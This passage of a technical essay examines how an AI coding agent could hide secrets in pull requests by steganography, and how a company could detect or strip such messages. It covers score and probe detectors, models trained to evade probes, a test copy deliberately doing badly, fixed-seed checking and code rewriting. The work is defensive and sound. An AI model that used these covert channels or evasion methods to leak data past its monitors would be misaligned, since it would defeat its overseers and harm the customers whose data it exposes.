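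Cachin's condition is very strict, because it must hold even against an inspector with unlimited computing power. In 2002 Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn considered an inspector with realistic computing power and proved that hidden messages can then escape detection almost completely. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues restate, if an inspection program wrongly flags a share α of honest outputs, it flags outputs with hidden messages with a probability of at most

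α + δ

where δ is the small chance of breaking the cryptography involved. A program that flags 1% of honest pull requests would therefore flag barely more than 1% of those with a hidden message. The program might as well pick pull requests at random.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- One-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography already relies on them.
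- The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the inspector does not have it.
- The sender has access to the distribution of normal output, so it knows what an honest model might have written.
- The text reaches the receiver unchanged.
- The message is short enough for the output to carry it.

The last assumption limits the sender more in code than in prose. The message can be no longer than roughly the output's min-entropy, which is −log2 of the probability of the most likely output. For the bug where that probability is 97%, the min-entropy is only 0.04 bits, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single change can carry a useful message. Longer changes with more open choices allow longer messages.

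The theorem also shows only that a suitable method exists, and the general method it uses is too slow to be practical. Language models have brought practical methods closer because they calculate the probability of every token, which gives a sender precise probabilities to match. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) describes several methods that aim to leave these probabilities unchanged at every step.

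### What this means for code review

If the assumptions hold, a better reviewer, such as a stronger model that reads every pull request, will not solve the problem, because the theorem covers every inspection program that runs in a realistic amount of time and sees only the output. Reviewing is still worthwhile because it catches clumsy senders and ordinary mistakes, but a clean review can't show that a pull request contains no hidden message.

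Whether the sender and receiver share a secret key depends on why the agent is leaking. Someone who tampered with the model could have built a key into it. If the key was instead planted in a bug report, the company could find it. A model acting on its own aims would need some knowledge that the receiver also has and the inspector lacks.

The sender must also imitate an honest model on a task it has only just seen, which a tampered model may do badly. The theorem does not establish how often real senders succeed, and researchers do not seem to have tested this on pull requests. The theorem is still a good reason for the company to look at more than the text.

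### Reading the model's scores

A model calculates each possible token's probability from a score, but readers see only the token it picks. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) compared what a detector could learn from the text with what it could learn from the full set of scores.

The researchers added a few trainable layers to an existing language model and trained it to hide random 128-bit secrets in its text while keeping the text as normal as possible. The model sent about 1.8 hidden bits per token, but about 12.8% of them appear to have arrived wrong even when nobody had edited the text. If those errors were independent, the useful rate was closer to 0.8 bits per token. Even that is several times the entropy that Redko and colleagues measured in GPU code, so the figure should not be applied to pull requests.

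A classifier given only features of the text reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.62. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen text with a hidden message as more suspicious than a randomly chosen text without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

A detector with an AUC of 0.62 is of little practical use. If its scores for texts with and without hidden messages follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 5% of texts without hidden messages would catch only about 11% of those with them. A classifier that read the model's scores for every possible token reached an AUC of 1.00. These scores show how the model rated the tokens it did not choose as well as the one it did, and training had evidently changed those ratings.

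This result is encouraging for a company that runs its own model, but it comes from one model, built by the same researchers who tested the detector. They could train the classifier on many examples with and without hidden messages, which a company suspicious of its own agent does not have.

A company that rents a model from a supplier may not get the scores. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that suppliers keep them private, because the scores can leak information and help outsiders copy the model. This is sensible for the supplier, but the customer can then inspect only the text, with an AUC of 0.62.

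### Probing a model for planted secrets

Before a model produces these scores, it processes the text through a series of layers, each passing a large set of numbers to the next. A probe is a small statistical model that estimates a particular fact from those numbers. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) used probes to look for secrets that a model was about to leak.

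They studied models fine-tuned (trained further) to hide data from the prompt in their answers, as in the earlier experiment with tampered models. They argue that comparing the output with normal text is not enough to detect this, because honest fine-tuning also changes what a model writes. They prove that a model could in theory hide large amounts of data without changing its output more than honest fine-tuning would, but their own models hid only one bit per token.

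Westphal and colleagues trained Llama and Ministral models with eight billion parameters to hide four-letter secrets, then tested two kinds of probe on them. For each test, they recorded activations from four layers while the model answered 1,000 prompts, each with a different secret.

The first kind of probe is for an inspector who has worked out how the model encodes its messages. It consists of 32 classifiers per layer, one for each hidden bit. At the last layer, the classifiers usually got 95% to 100% of the bits right in the tampered models, compared with about 60% in the untampered originals. They did worse with one of the four encodings.

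The second kind of probe is for an inspector who suspects a leak but doesn't know the encoding. It predicts a numerical representation of the secret. Its predictions were more accurate for the tampered models than for the originals, although the difference was less clear for a version of Ministral in which training had changed all the weights. In a further test, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that not even the receiver could read the secret. The probe still distinguished most of the tampered models from the originals, so an inspector can detect this tampering without decoding the message.

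A high probe score alone proves very little, because any model that has read a secret will have some trace of it in its internal numbers. The inspector therefore needs an untampered copy of the same model for comparison. The inspector must also plant known secrets and guess what kind of data the model would leak. In these experiments the secret was four letters in the prompt. A coding agent might instead leak a conclusion drawn from a week of logs, and nobody seems to have tested a probe on anything like that.

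The payment company would use probes to test a model before adopting it. They would not replace the review of each pull request.

### Models trained to evade the probes

*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The tampered models hid 32-bit secrets and sent 38% to 62% of them without error. The researchers used a linear probe, like the second kind in the earlier study, and added a small neural network that could detect more complicated patterns.

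The researchers set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate and flagged a model only if its score exceeded the threshold at every layer they checked. The linear probe caught four of the five models, missing Qwen3-14B, and the neural network caught all but Llama-3.1-8B. Together the two probes caught all five, but flagging a model whenever either one fires could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 10%.

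After further training designed to defeat such probes, neither probe could detect any of the five models. The researchers then replaced their test prompts, which had varied widely in wording, with prompts that followed one sentence template and differed only in topic. With the new prompts, both probes could again distinguish all five tampered models from the originals.

Westphal and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument. To escape the probes, a model must mix the secret with incidental variation, such as differences in how people phrase the same request. A probe then has difficulty reading the secret unless it can separate the two. Prompts with nearly identical wording contain less of this variation, so more of the secret is left unmixed.

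The inspector has to watch the model while it processes the controlled prompts, which is easy in a laboratory. But a coding agent's normal input is a mixture of files, logs and test results that no template could cover. The company could still build a set of nearly identical practice repositories and plant a different secret in each, but that would go beyond the published test. The researchers warn that they studied one narrow kind of attack and that their recovery method may not work in general. A tamperer who expects the controlled prompts might also prepare for them.

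A positive probe result would be a good reason to reject a model, but I would not treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

### Testing whether the code helps a receiver

A hidden message is useful only if somebody can act on it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this fact to look for hidden messages without comparing the text to normal output. They give the same text to two models, a receiver that may know how to read a hidden message and a trusted sentinel of similar ability that does not.

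Both models do a task with and without the text, and the inspector measures how much the text improves each one's results. If those improvements are *I*<sub>rec</sub> and *I*<sub>sen</sub>, the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*<sub>rec</sub> − *I*<sub>sen</sub>

Suppose the payment company wants to know whether its agent's code reveals which customers asked for refunds in March. It asks a fresh copy of the agent, which has not seen the private files, about each customer, with and without the published code. The code raises the copy's accuracy from 50% to 90%, but raises a trusted model's accuracy only from 50% to 55%. The gap between these improvements is 40 − 5 = 35 percentage points. Dividing it by the copy's 40-point improvement gives a normalised gap of 0.88, meaning that the trusted model could not use 88% of the benefit the copy got from the code.

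Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models' written reasoning. In one experiment, they trained models to track a series of coin flips using private codewords. Reading the reasoning improved the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel had none of the codewords, 0.29 when it had some of them, and about zero when the sentinel and receiver were the same model. In another experiment, a version of GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning about a programming task in cipher, and the gap grew with more training. However, the hidden information was in the reasoning, not in the program.

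The gap has an advantage over tests that look for unusual text because it depends on how useful the information is, not on how many bits it takes up. One bit that reveals whether the company is for sale could produce a large gap. But the inspector has to ask the right question, since a test about refunds would miss a leak about the sale.

The inspector also needs a receiver to test. If a model acts on its own aims and writes for other copies of itself, the company can use one of those copies as the receiver, though a copy that recognises the test could deliberately do badly. If an attacker holds the only key, the company has no suitable receiver, and the gap may be zero even though the attacker can read everything.

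A zero gap can also mean that the leak is openly visible. If the agent pastes a password into a comment, the receiver and the sentinel benefit equally, so the company would still need its scanner to catch such leaks.

### Recomputing the output

Inference verification means running a model's calculation again to check that its output came from the model in the normal way. It works because a language model's random choices are usually not random in the strict sense. A program generates them from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same input and seed should choose the same tokens. Rinberg and colleagues use this for fixed-seed checking, which works as follows:

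1. The system records each input and output, the seed and the exact version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted server picks some of these records at random and loads a trusted copy of the model.
3. The server passes the input and the recorded output through the model together, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It uses the seed to recreate the random choice at each position and works out which token the model should have picked.
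5. It compares that token with the recorded one and estimates how likely the recorded token was, allowing for small numerical errors.
6. It flags tokens that are too unlikely.

Suppose the model gives "total" a probability of 60% and "amount" 40%. One common method uses the seed to generate a random number, then picks "total" if the number is below 0.6 and "amount" if it is higher. If the number is 0.2 but the code contains "amount", something has interfered with the choice. If the number is 0.5999, a tiny error in the probabilities could explain why the code contains "amount".

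Such errors occur because computers round numbers, which can make the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can change with the load on the machine. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points they recorded, the answers had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

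Checking an answer also takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process the whole recorded answer in a single pass, while a model writes one token at a time. A mismatch at one position doesn't affect the rest of the check, because each position uses the recorded text that came before it.

### How much could still get through

An intruder who wants to avoid detection can choose only tokens that the server would accept. If the server would accept *k* tokens at a position, that position can leak at most log2(*k*) bits. Adding these up over all positions gives an upper limit on the total leak, whatever method the intruder uses. The watermark experiments could not provide such a limit.

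Rinberg and colleagues tested the check on four open models, using 500 prompts from real chat conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the extractable information to less than 0.5%, which would slow an intruder at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

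The paper gives two figures for the false-positive rate, which differ by a factor of 100. The abstract puts it below 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 1%, while the introduction gives 10<sup>−2</sup>%, which is 0.01%, or one in 10,000. The appendix charts show the rate in percent, which makes the introduction's figure more likely, but the paper does not confirm it. In a 400-token refund fix, a 1% rate would produce about four false alarms, while a 0.01% rate would produce about one in every 25 such fixes.

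A 200-fold slowdown protects something as large as a model much better than it protects a password. An arbitrary token can carry about 16 bits. If the 0.5% refers to that maximum, an intruder could still send up to 0.08 bits per token, or 32 bits in a 400-token fix, which is enough for an identity number. The figure for code should be lower, since code usually leaves the model fewer choices than chat does, but Rinberg and colleagues did not test code separately.

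Checking only a sample of the output also works better against large thefts than small ones. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, checking about 460 random messages gives a 99% chance of examining at least one of them. But an agent might need only one pull request to leak a password. If the company checked one in ten, that pull request would have a 90% chance of going unchecked, so the company should check every pull request.

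The guarantee also holds only if the verification server is trustworthy and the intruder can't alter the records, predict which ones the server will check, influence the seeds or send data by another route, such as the timing of answers. A company that rents its model would have to rely on the supplier to run the check, because it has neither the model's weights nor the supplier's records.

### A model that leaks by design

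Fixed-seed checking catches an intruder who changes a model's output as it leaves the server, or a server that secretly runs a different model. Rinberg and colleagues state that it does not protect against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. The same limit applies to a customer's secrets. If somebody trained the model to hide passwords in variable names, the trusted copy will produce the same names and every token will pass the check.

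Planted instructions pass for the same reason, since the server repeats the calculation with the planted text still in the input. A model that leaks on its own initiative also passes. Fixed-seed checking therefore misses all three deliberate causes that the payment company has to worry about, unless the tampering affects the copy of the model that serves the company but not the trusted copy.

Fixed-seed checking can still make other tests more useful. A company that has probed a model for planted secrets needs to know that the same model wrote its pull requests, and the check can confirm this. But if the probes missed tampering, the code will still pass the check, because the tampered model did write it.

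## What rewriting the code removes

Hidden messages can defeat every practical inspection program only if the text reaches the receiver unchanged. The payment company can prevent this by rewriting the agent's code before publishing it, even without knowing whether the code contains a message. If the agent chose between the variable names "total" and "amount" to reveal a fact about a customer, and a program then renames every such variable "total", the receiver learns nothing from the name.

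Let *X* be the secret, *Y* the agent's code and *Z* the rewritten code. If the rewriter works only from *Y*, then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*) and *I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *H*(*Z*)

Rewriting cannot add information about the secret, and the rewritten code cannot carry more bits than its own entropy. Suppose the agent could have written the refund fix in 1,024 acceptable ways, enough to encode ten bits, and the rewriter reduces these to four versions. The rewritten code can then leak at most two bits, however well the agent hid its message.

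Most of the measurements come from research on code watermarks, where the researchers want a mark to survive and treat anyone who rewrites the code as an attacker. A company that wants to clean its code wants the rewriting to succeed, and it can use the same results to get some idea of what a hidden message could survive.

### Active wardens

Researchers who study hidden communication call the party between sender and receiver a warden. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) distinguishes passive wardens, which only monitor what passes, from active wardens, which also interfere with it. Wartime postal censors interfered crudely by striking out harmless-looking sentences at random in case one held a message.

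*Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens* (Fisk and colleagues, 2002) examined how a firewall could do the same job automatically. It introduced minimal requisite fidelity, a level of accuracy that is still acceptable to users but destroys hidden messages. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes such wardens as preserving the open communication while removing anything extraneous or ambiguous. A warden for pull requests would alter everything that the task does not need.

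Fisk and colleagues concentrated on network traffic because published standards define what each part of a message means. Nobody can define so precisely which details of a photograph matter. Source code falls between the two. The language's rules determine what a program does, so a tool can safely change its spacing, but people may disagree about whether a rewritten comment is still helpful.

### Layout and comments

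Choi and colleagues use a four-level scale for changes to code. The first level is formatting. The second includes renaming variables and reordering statements, and the third swaps one form of expression for another. At the fourth, a model rewrites the whole program.

Removing invisible characters does almost no harm, except in programs whose quoted text needs them. Removing comments deletes the explanation of the fix, along with some comments that have a function, such as a licence notice or an instruction to a checking tool to ignore a line. The company itself would have to list the exceptions, because an agent that could add to the list could keep any comment.

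A formatter usually makes code easier to read with little effect on what it does, and it removes very little beyond layout. Nie and colleagues ran the formatter Black on marked Python programs, and their detector still recognised between 97% and 100% of them. Choi and colleagues prove that formatting leaves all their marks intact, because the marks are in the syntax tree.

Prose needs a different treatment from code because no formatter can standardize English wording. Paraphrasing can work well. In the earlier experiment that hid about 1.8 bits per token, it raised the share of wrong bits from 12.8% to 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a paraphrase can also make a technical explanation less precise, so someone has to check that the new comment is still true.

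### One standard form

A formatter's output is an example of a canonical form, one fixed way of writing all the programs that a set of rules treats as equivalent. If *f* is the tool and *c* and *c*′ are any two programs that the rules treat as equivalent, then

*f*(*c*) = *f*(*c*′)

The receiver sees the same text whichever version the agent wrote, so the choice between them conveys nothing.

A tool could apply this to names by calling the variables in each function v1, v2, v3 and so on, in order of appearance. This removes every choice of wording for those variables, but a reader who sees "v3" instead of "refunded_total" can no longer tell from the name what the number is.

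The company could recover some readability by giving the numbered version to a trusted model and asking it for meaningful names. The inequality at the start still applies, so a model that isn't given the agent's names can't restore whatever they conveyed. But it might give a variable a misleading name, so an engineer would have to check the result.

Expressions can have canonical forms too. Before Choi and colleagues' program adds its mark, it puts all variable names in one style and converts expressions from its eight interchangeable pairs to a standard form for each pair. A defender who ran only this step would overwrite every choice the scheme uses.

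Some of these expressions are interchangeable only under certain conditions. In Python, *a* + *b* and *b* + *a* give the same result for two numbers but not for two pieces of text. Choi and colleagues report that all 1,750 marked files still parsed, meaning that Python could read them, but a file that parses can still do the wrong thing. A safe tool would have to determine what kind of data each variable holds, which Python does not require programmers to state.

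Regrouping a sum can also change its result, because computers round fractions at each step. In ordinary Python arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. *CLASP* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless includes regrouping in a list of changes that should not affect behaviour. A tool that regrouped the refund calculation could bring back the refund bug's missing cent.

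### Why partial edits may achieve little

A sender who expects some editing can repeat the message or add check bits. In one test on files with about 22 variables each, Choi and colleagues recovered the identifier from 97.6% of files after renaming eight variables, and from 16.2% after renaming 16. A company that renamed a few variables in every file might therefore leave the whole message recoverable, and it would have no way to tell.

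Renaming every variable may not remove a hidden message either. Xu and colleagues renamed every variable in programs carrying SynMark's eight-bit message and still read 82% to 84% of the bits correctly with two of their models. If the errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each program still carries 2.6 to 2.9 bits of information, down from 3.5 to 3.9 before the renaming. Nie and colleagues' mark survived random renaming in 96% to 98.7% of cases because it uses the form of expressions as well as names.

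Changes to structure do more damage to SynMark. When Xu and colleagues applied one to three random rewrites to each program from a third model, for example to its loops or conditions, the share of correct bits fell from 80% to 64%. On the same assumptions, the information per program falls from about 2.3 bits to 0.5. SynMark was unusually well prepared for these rewrites, because its training had included the same kinds. A refactoring tool, which reorganises code by fixed rules, had much less effect on Nie and colleagues' mark. Their detector still recognised 92% to 98% of the programs.

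Older watermarks were more fragile. Suresh, Ugare and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Watermarking of LLM-Generated Code Robust?*, tested a common one on code from Llama-7B. Detection fell from 79% to 57% after five rounds of renaming, and to 22% after they wrapped five randomly chosen statements in error-handling code. No maintainer would want that error handling in a real project, because it has no purpose.

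Longer files can give the sender an advantage because they have more room for repetition. When Choi and colleagues randomly altered 10% of the places that held the mark, they recovered the identifier from 9.8% of the smallest files and 94.1% of the largest.

However, their scheme relies on a secret key. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, studied hidden channels without a key and found nearly the opposite. The number of errors needed to disrupt such a channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. For a text 100 times longer, the warden needs at most about ten times as many errors, so the share of the text it must alter shrinks. Modest edits may therefore be quite effective against a model that acts on its own aims and shares no key with its receiver, but they are a poor defence if somebody built a key into the model during training.

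### Minifiers

A minifier makes code smaller by removing comments and spaces, shortening names and sometimes simplifying expressions. Websites often use one so their pages load faster. An obfuscator makes similar changes so the code is hard to understand.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disappearing Ink*, used two Python tools and two JavaScript tools to rewrite code carrying three well-known watermarks. These watermarks depend on short sequences of neighbouring tokens, which the tools break up. Before the rewriting, each watermark had settings that did little harm to code from a Llama model and let its detector reach an AUROC (also called AUC, where 0.5 is guessing) above 0.9. Afterwards, all but nine of 1,280 results were between 0.4 and 0.6. The detectors also failed on code for larger tasks taken from real repositories.

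Rewriting rarely broke working programs. Three of the tools broke none of the programs that had passed their tests, and the fourth broke 0.21% of them. The failures that Zhang and colleagues inspected all occurred because the tool turned a list-like value with a single item into the item itself.

The rewritten code is clearly harder to read, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure readability. In one of their examples, a function that searches a text for adverbs ends up squeezed into a couple of lines, with variables called A, B and C. The rewrite keeps the function's name, because other code may call it, and the search pattern, because the function wouldn't work without it.

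The payment company can minify its code with little loss if it publishes only a finished package for the shops to install, but it can't reasonably minify source code that people are meant to read and improve. Even if it kept a readable private copy and published a minified one, outsiders would have trouble proposing changes.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than chance at finding its watermark, but the code may still carry other information. All three watermarks were designed without these tools in mind. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* warns of hidden channels that adapt to get past filters. If the company always uses the same minifier, a sender can hide information in the choices that the minifier leaves unchanged.

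### A random walk that forgets where it started

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why rewriting works. They start with a set of small edits that do not change what a program does, such as renaming a variable or deleting a comment. A rewriting tool repeatedly applies a randomly chosen available edit, a process mathematicians call a random walk.

Suppose the refund fix contains ten independent two-way choices. At each step, the tool picks one of the ten at random and decides it again by tossing a coin. It takes about 29 steps on average to pick every choice at least once. After that, all 1,024 versions are equally likely, whichever one the agent wrote. After 100 steps, the chance that the tool has missed any of the ten is below 0.03%.

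Real edits are less tidy, since deleting a comment, for example, also removes the option of rewording it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the walk still forgets its starting point if it meets three conditions:

- The tool can undo every edit with some later edit.
- At each step there is some chance that it changes nothing.
- The walk can reach only a finite number of programs. Their own tool ensures this by keeping the code's length within a fixed range.

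The first condition means that if the walk can get from one program to another, it can also get back. All the programs that can reach one another form a class. The second prevents the walk from getting stuck in a regular cycle, in which the number of steps would reveal something about the start. A standard theorem then says that the probabilities of the possible results settle down to one fixed distribution, π. If *p*(*c*,*t*) is the distribution after *t* steps from program *c*, then for every *c* in the class

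*p*(*c*,*t*) → π as *t* → ∞

Every program belongs to exactly one class, and after enough rewriting steps, the only thing about the agent's code that affects the result is its class. If the agent can choose among *m* classes, the rewritten code can therefore carry at most log2(*m*) bits, whatever scheme the agent used. A fix that stores amounts as whole cents and one that rounds at the end are probably in different classes, because no series of renamings and similar edits turns one into the other. If so, rewriting removes the choices the agent made within a class but preserves its choice between these two fixes.

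A shorter walk leaves a little more information about which version the agent wrote. If the distribution after the walk is within ε of π in total variation, the probability of any event is within ε of its probability under π. A receiver trying to tell which of two versions in the same class the agent wrote can then be right at most ½ + ε of the time. With ε at 0.02, that is 52%, compared with 50% for a random guess.

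### What the theorem assumes

Everything so far about a single class is proved. To show that a watermark's detector will fail, Zhang and colleagues also need to assume that the detector is equally likely to fire in every class, which they call distribution consistency. This assumption could be false. If the detector fired on every program in one class, a walk that started there would never leave that class, and the detector would keep firing.

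Under this assumption, if the detector wrongly flags a share ε<sub>pos</sub> of unmarked programs, then after a long enough walk it misses a share

1 − ε<sub>pos</sub>

of the marked ones. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would miss 99% of them. After a shorter walk, still ε away from the final distribution, it would miss at least 1 − ε<sub>pos</sub> − ε.

Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,620 strongly marked Python programs. They ran 30 random walks of 100 steps from each and compared the detector's scores with those it gives ordinary code. A statistical test showed no significant difference for 1,557 programs, or 96.11%. A test at the 5% level would flag about 5% of the programs by chance even if the assumption held for all of them, so the remaining 4% are not evidence of failure.

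The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because 30 scores per program are too few to detect a small leftover signal. The test's walks may also have been too short. They took 100 steps, while the paper's upper limit on how many steps a walk may need grows with the cube of the code's length. Real walks may settle much sooner than that limit, but a company relying on the theorem would need evidence that its own walks are long enough.

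The assumption also applies only to marks based on neighbouring tokens. Zhang and colleagues note that a scheme based on a program's structure or function could survive a tool that changes only the surface of the code. For confinement, the company is safer relying on the part about classes, which doesn't depend on the scheme. The company would then have to count the classes, which nobody has done for a pull request.

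A random walk also produces worse code than a canonical form, because the tool must be free to pick odd names and add pointless comments, which clutter the result. Where a canonical form is available, it removes the same choices without the clutter.

### Rewriting by another model

A language model can rewrite code thoroughly and keep it readable. Choi and colleagues asked each of five models to refactor 250 marked files while keeping the code's behaviour identical, then tried to recover the identifier.

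| Rewriting model | Files in which the identifier survived |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |

The four stronger models left the identifier in six of 1,000 files. GPT-3.5-turbo left it in 82 of 250, often because it renamed some variables and kept others. Today's models are far more capable than any of these, so they could presumably rewrite a file at least as completely. But they might choose to keep names that are already clear, as a good engineer would when asked to tidy some code.

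Choi and colleagues also prove that no mark of their kind can survive a rewriter whose output depends only on what the program does. Such a rewriter would treat two programs that behave identically the same way, so the receiver could only guess the identifier, with a one in 2<sup>24</sup> chance of being right. None of the five models met this condition exactly, because each of them read the marked code. The company could come closer by giving the rewriter a description of the required behaviour and a set of tests instead of the agent's code. But someone trustworthy would have to write the description, and the new code might behave differently from the original wherever the description left gaps.

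Part of an identifier may also survive when the reported survival rate is zero, because Choi and colleagues counted a success only when they recovered the whole identifier. Nie and colleagues used an easier test, which only required detecting that a mark was present. Their detector still found the mark in 51% to 54% of cases after GPT-4o had rewritten the programs. In their tests on unmarked code, the false-alarm rate was about 3% or lower.

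The CLASP experiment gives a more direct estimate of how much information survives rewriting. Xu and colleagues put four bits in each short function and had GPT-4o rewrite it. They still read 77% to 83% of the bits correctly, while accuracy for two rival schemes fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Under the same assumptions about errors as for SynMark, between 0.9 and 1.4 bits of information per function survived.

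CLASP did better because its reader has a collection of the original functions and compares the rewritten code with the closest match. An outsider reading the refund fix would not normally have an unmarked copy, so these figures probably overstate the leak in the payment case. They do show that GPT-4o left traces of the earlier code that a well-informed reader could find.

Xu and colleagues also ran each function's tests after several kinds of edit. The table gives the share of CLASP's functions that passed.

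| Language | Before editing | All variables renamed | Up to three random changes | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 99.3% | 87.3% | 82.3% | 99.2% |
| JavaScript | 99.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| C++ | 99.4% | 86.9% | 91.2% | 99.7% |
| Python | 99.7% | 88.3% | 95.2% | 99.4% |

Surprisingly, the complete rewrite did the least harm. Renaming a variable should not affect what a program does, so the losses in that column presumably come from bugs in the researchers' renaming tool. The minifiers that Zhang and colleagues used broke almost nothing, which suggests that a company should use a mature tool rather than write its own.

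These were short, self-contained functions with tests already written. Other code depends on the refund module, and the module's tests may not cover every currency. If the second model rewrites the whole module, an engineer may also have to review several hundred lines instead of the forty the agent changed.

### What survives a complete rewrite

A rewriter has to preserve the program's behaviour, so the agent can still hide a secret in any choice that affects that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues expect a program's function, design and broad order of steps to remain stable under the edits they studied.

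Constants are the simplest example of something that can survive rewriting. If the agent adds a time limit to a request and any whole number of seconds from 20 to 51 would be acceptable, its choice among those 32 values can carry five bits. A minifier may write the number differently and a second model may give it a clearer name, but neither can safely change the value without knowing that another would work. Quoted text, such as error messages that the shops' programs might look for, can survive in the same way.

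The choice of packages usually survives too, because replacing one package with another can change behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. The choice of algorithm is less certain to survive. A model asked to refactor may replace a slow method with a faster one or leave a sound method alone, and the company can't count on either.

The company can more easily control the details that rewriting handles worst if it decides them in advance. It can set the time limit itself, supply the text of error messages and forbid new packages. This applies Lampson's masking rule to parts of a program, and the rule works best on these details.

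No tool can put all programs with the same behaviour into a single canonical form while preserving that behaviour. For any program *P*, we can write one program that prints "done" and stops, and another that runs *P* with its output hidden and then prints "done". These two programs behave identically exactly when *P* eventually stops. Comparing their canonical forms would therefore show whether *P* stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every program.

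Any real tool therefore recognises only some equivalent programs as equivalent, and the agent can still choose among those that the tool treats as different. There is also no general procedure for confirming that every rewrite has preserved behaviour. Developers can often prove that two particular programs do the same thing, but most companies rely on tests, which, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, can't cover every case.

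### The rewriter also needs confining

The rewriter makes the final choices in the published code, so it can leak information as well. Lampson's transitivity rule requires a program that handles the customer's data to be confined unless the customer trusts it. The company can trust a formatter fairly easily because anyone can read its code. A formatter also produces the same output from the same input each time, so the company can check its output against that of a separately obtained copy.

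A language model is much harder to trust with the rewriting. Another copy of the agent would be the worst choice because, if somebody tampered with the model during training, the copy could recognise the hidden message in the original code and hide it again in the rewritten version.

A rewriter can also pass on its own preferences without any such plan. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), researchers told a language model to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. The researchers then trained another copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, this copy's preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a copy trained on paraphrases by a model without the instruction. For eagles,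 the difference was 11.1 points.

The trait passed on even when the sentences criticized the animal. When the paraphrased sentences criticized dolphins, the preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls.

In this experiment, the biased model wrote the paraphrases itself. The result shows that a rewriter can leave its own mark in the wording even when it keeps the meaning fixed. The experiment did not test whether a hidden trait would survive paraphrasing by a neutral model. It used English sentences, and both models had the same origin. As with the earlier work on subliminal learning, the result matters mainly to a company that plans to train its next model on the cleaned code.

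The company can limit what an untrusted rewriter can leak. Removing comments and standardising names first leaves the rewriter less of the agent's message to read, and removes any instructions the agent left for it in comments. Starting a fresh session for each change satisfies Lampson's memoryless rule. Most importantly, the rewriter doesn't need the week of logs, the customer records or the database password. If it sees only the cleaned code and the tests, and the tests contain no real customer data, it can pass on only the secrets that the agent has already got through to it.

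## Keeping secrets out of the model's reach

A rewriter that never sees the database password cannot leak it, and neither can the agent. Let *X* be the secret and *V* everything the agent has to go on: the task, the files, the results of its tools, and whatever it retains from training or earlier sessions. The agent's code *Y* depends on the secret only through *V*, so

*I*(*X*;*Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*V*)

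If nothing in *V* depends on the secret, the right-hand side is zero and so is the leak. This is true even if somebody tampered with the model or planted an instruction in the bug report. Making *V* independent of the secret is the only control that reduces the leak of a given secret to zero without restricting how the agent writes the fix.

The condition also covers anything derived from the secret. An error message that quotes part of a key reveals that part to the agent, and a customer's record with the name removed still contains information about that customer.

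### Credentials the agent can use but not see

The agent may have to run the refund tests against a database that requires a password, but it doesn't need the password itself. The company can put a placeholder in the configuration file and route the agent's requests through a broker, a program outside the agent's environment that adds the real password to each request, so the agent never receives it. Anthropic describes this pattern in its guidance on deploying Claude Code securely.

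Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar design for the cloud version of Claude Code. The agent runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its programs can reach. Git credentials and signing keys stay outside the sandbox, and a proxy handles the agent's git interactions.

These designs protect the credentials that the broker or proxy holds, but not a password that somebody saved in the repository or one that a poorly written skill prints into the agent's record. The agent can still use the access that a hidden password provides. If the broker runs any database query the agent sends, the agent can read every customer's record without ever seeing the password. The broker should therefore accept only the requests the task needs, and it should remove the password from any error message it passes back.

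### Invented customers

The refund bug depends on the currency and the amounts, not on the customer, so an engineer can replace the real customers in the test data with a dozen invented ones whose refunds produce the same rounding error. Removing the names from real records protects customers less, because an unusual amount and a date may be enough to identify someone.

Invented data contains only the oddities that its author thought of. If the bug appears only in a real record, an engineer with permission to see that record can work out what triggers it and reproduce the fault with other values. The week of logs needs similar treatment, since the agent probably needs the error messages but not the customer details around them.

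### Files the agent may not read

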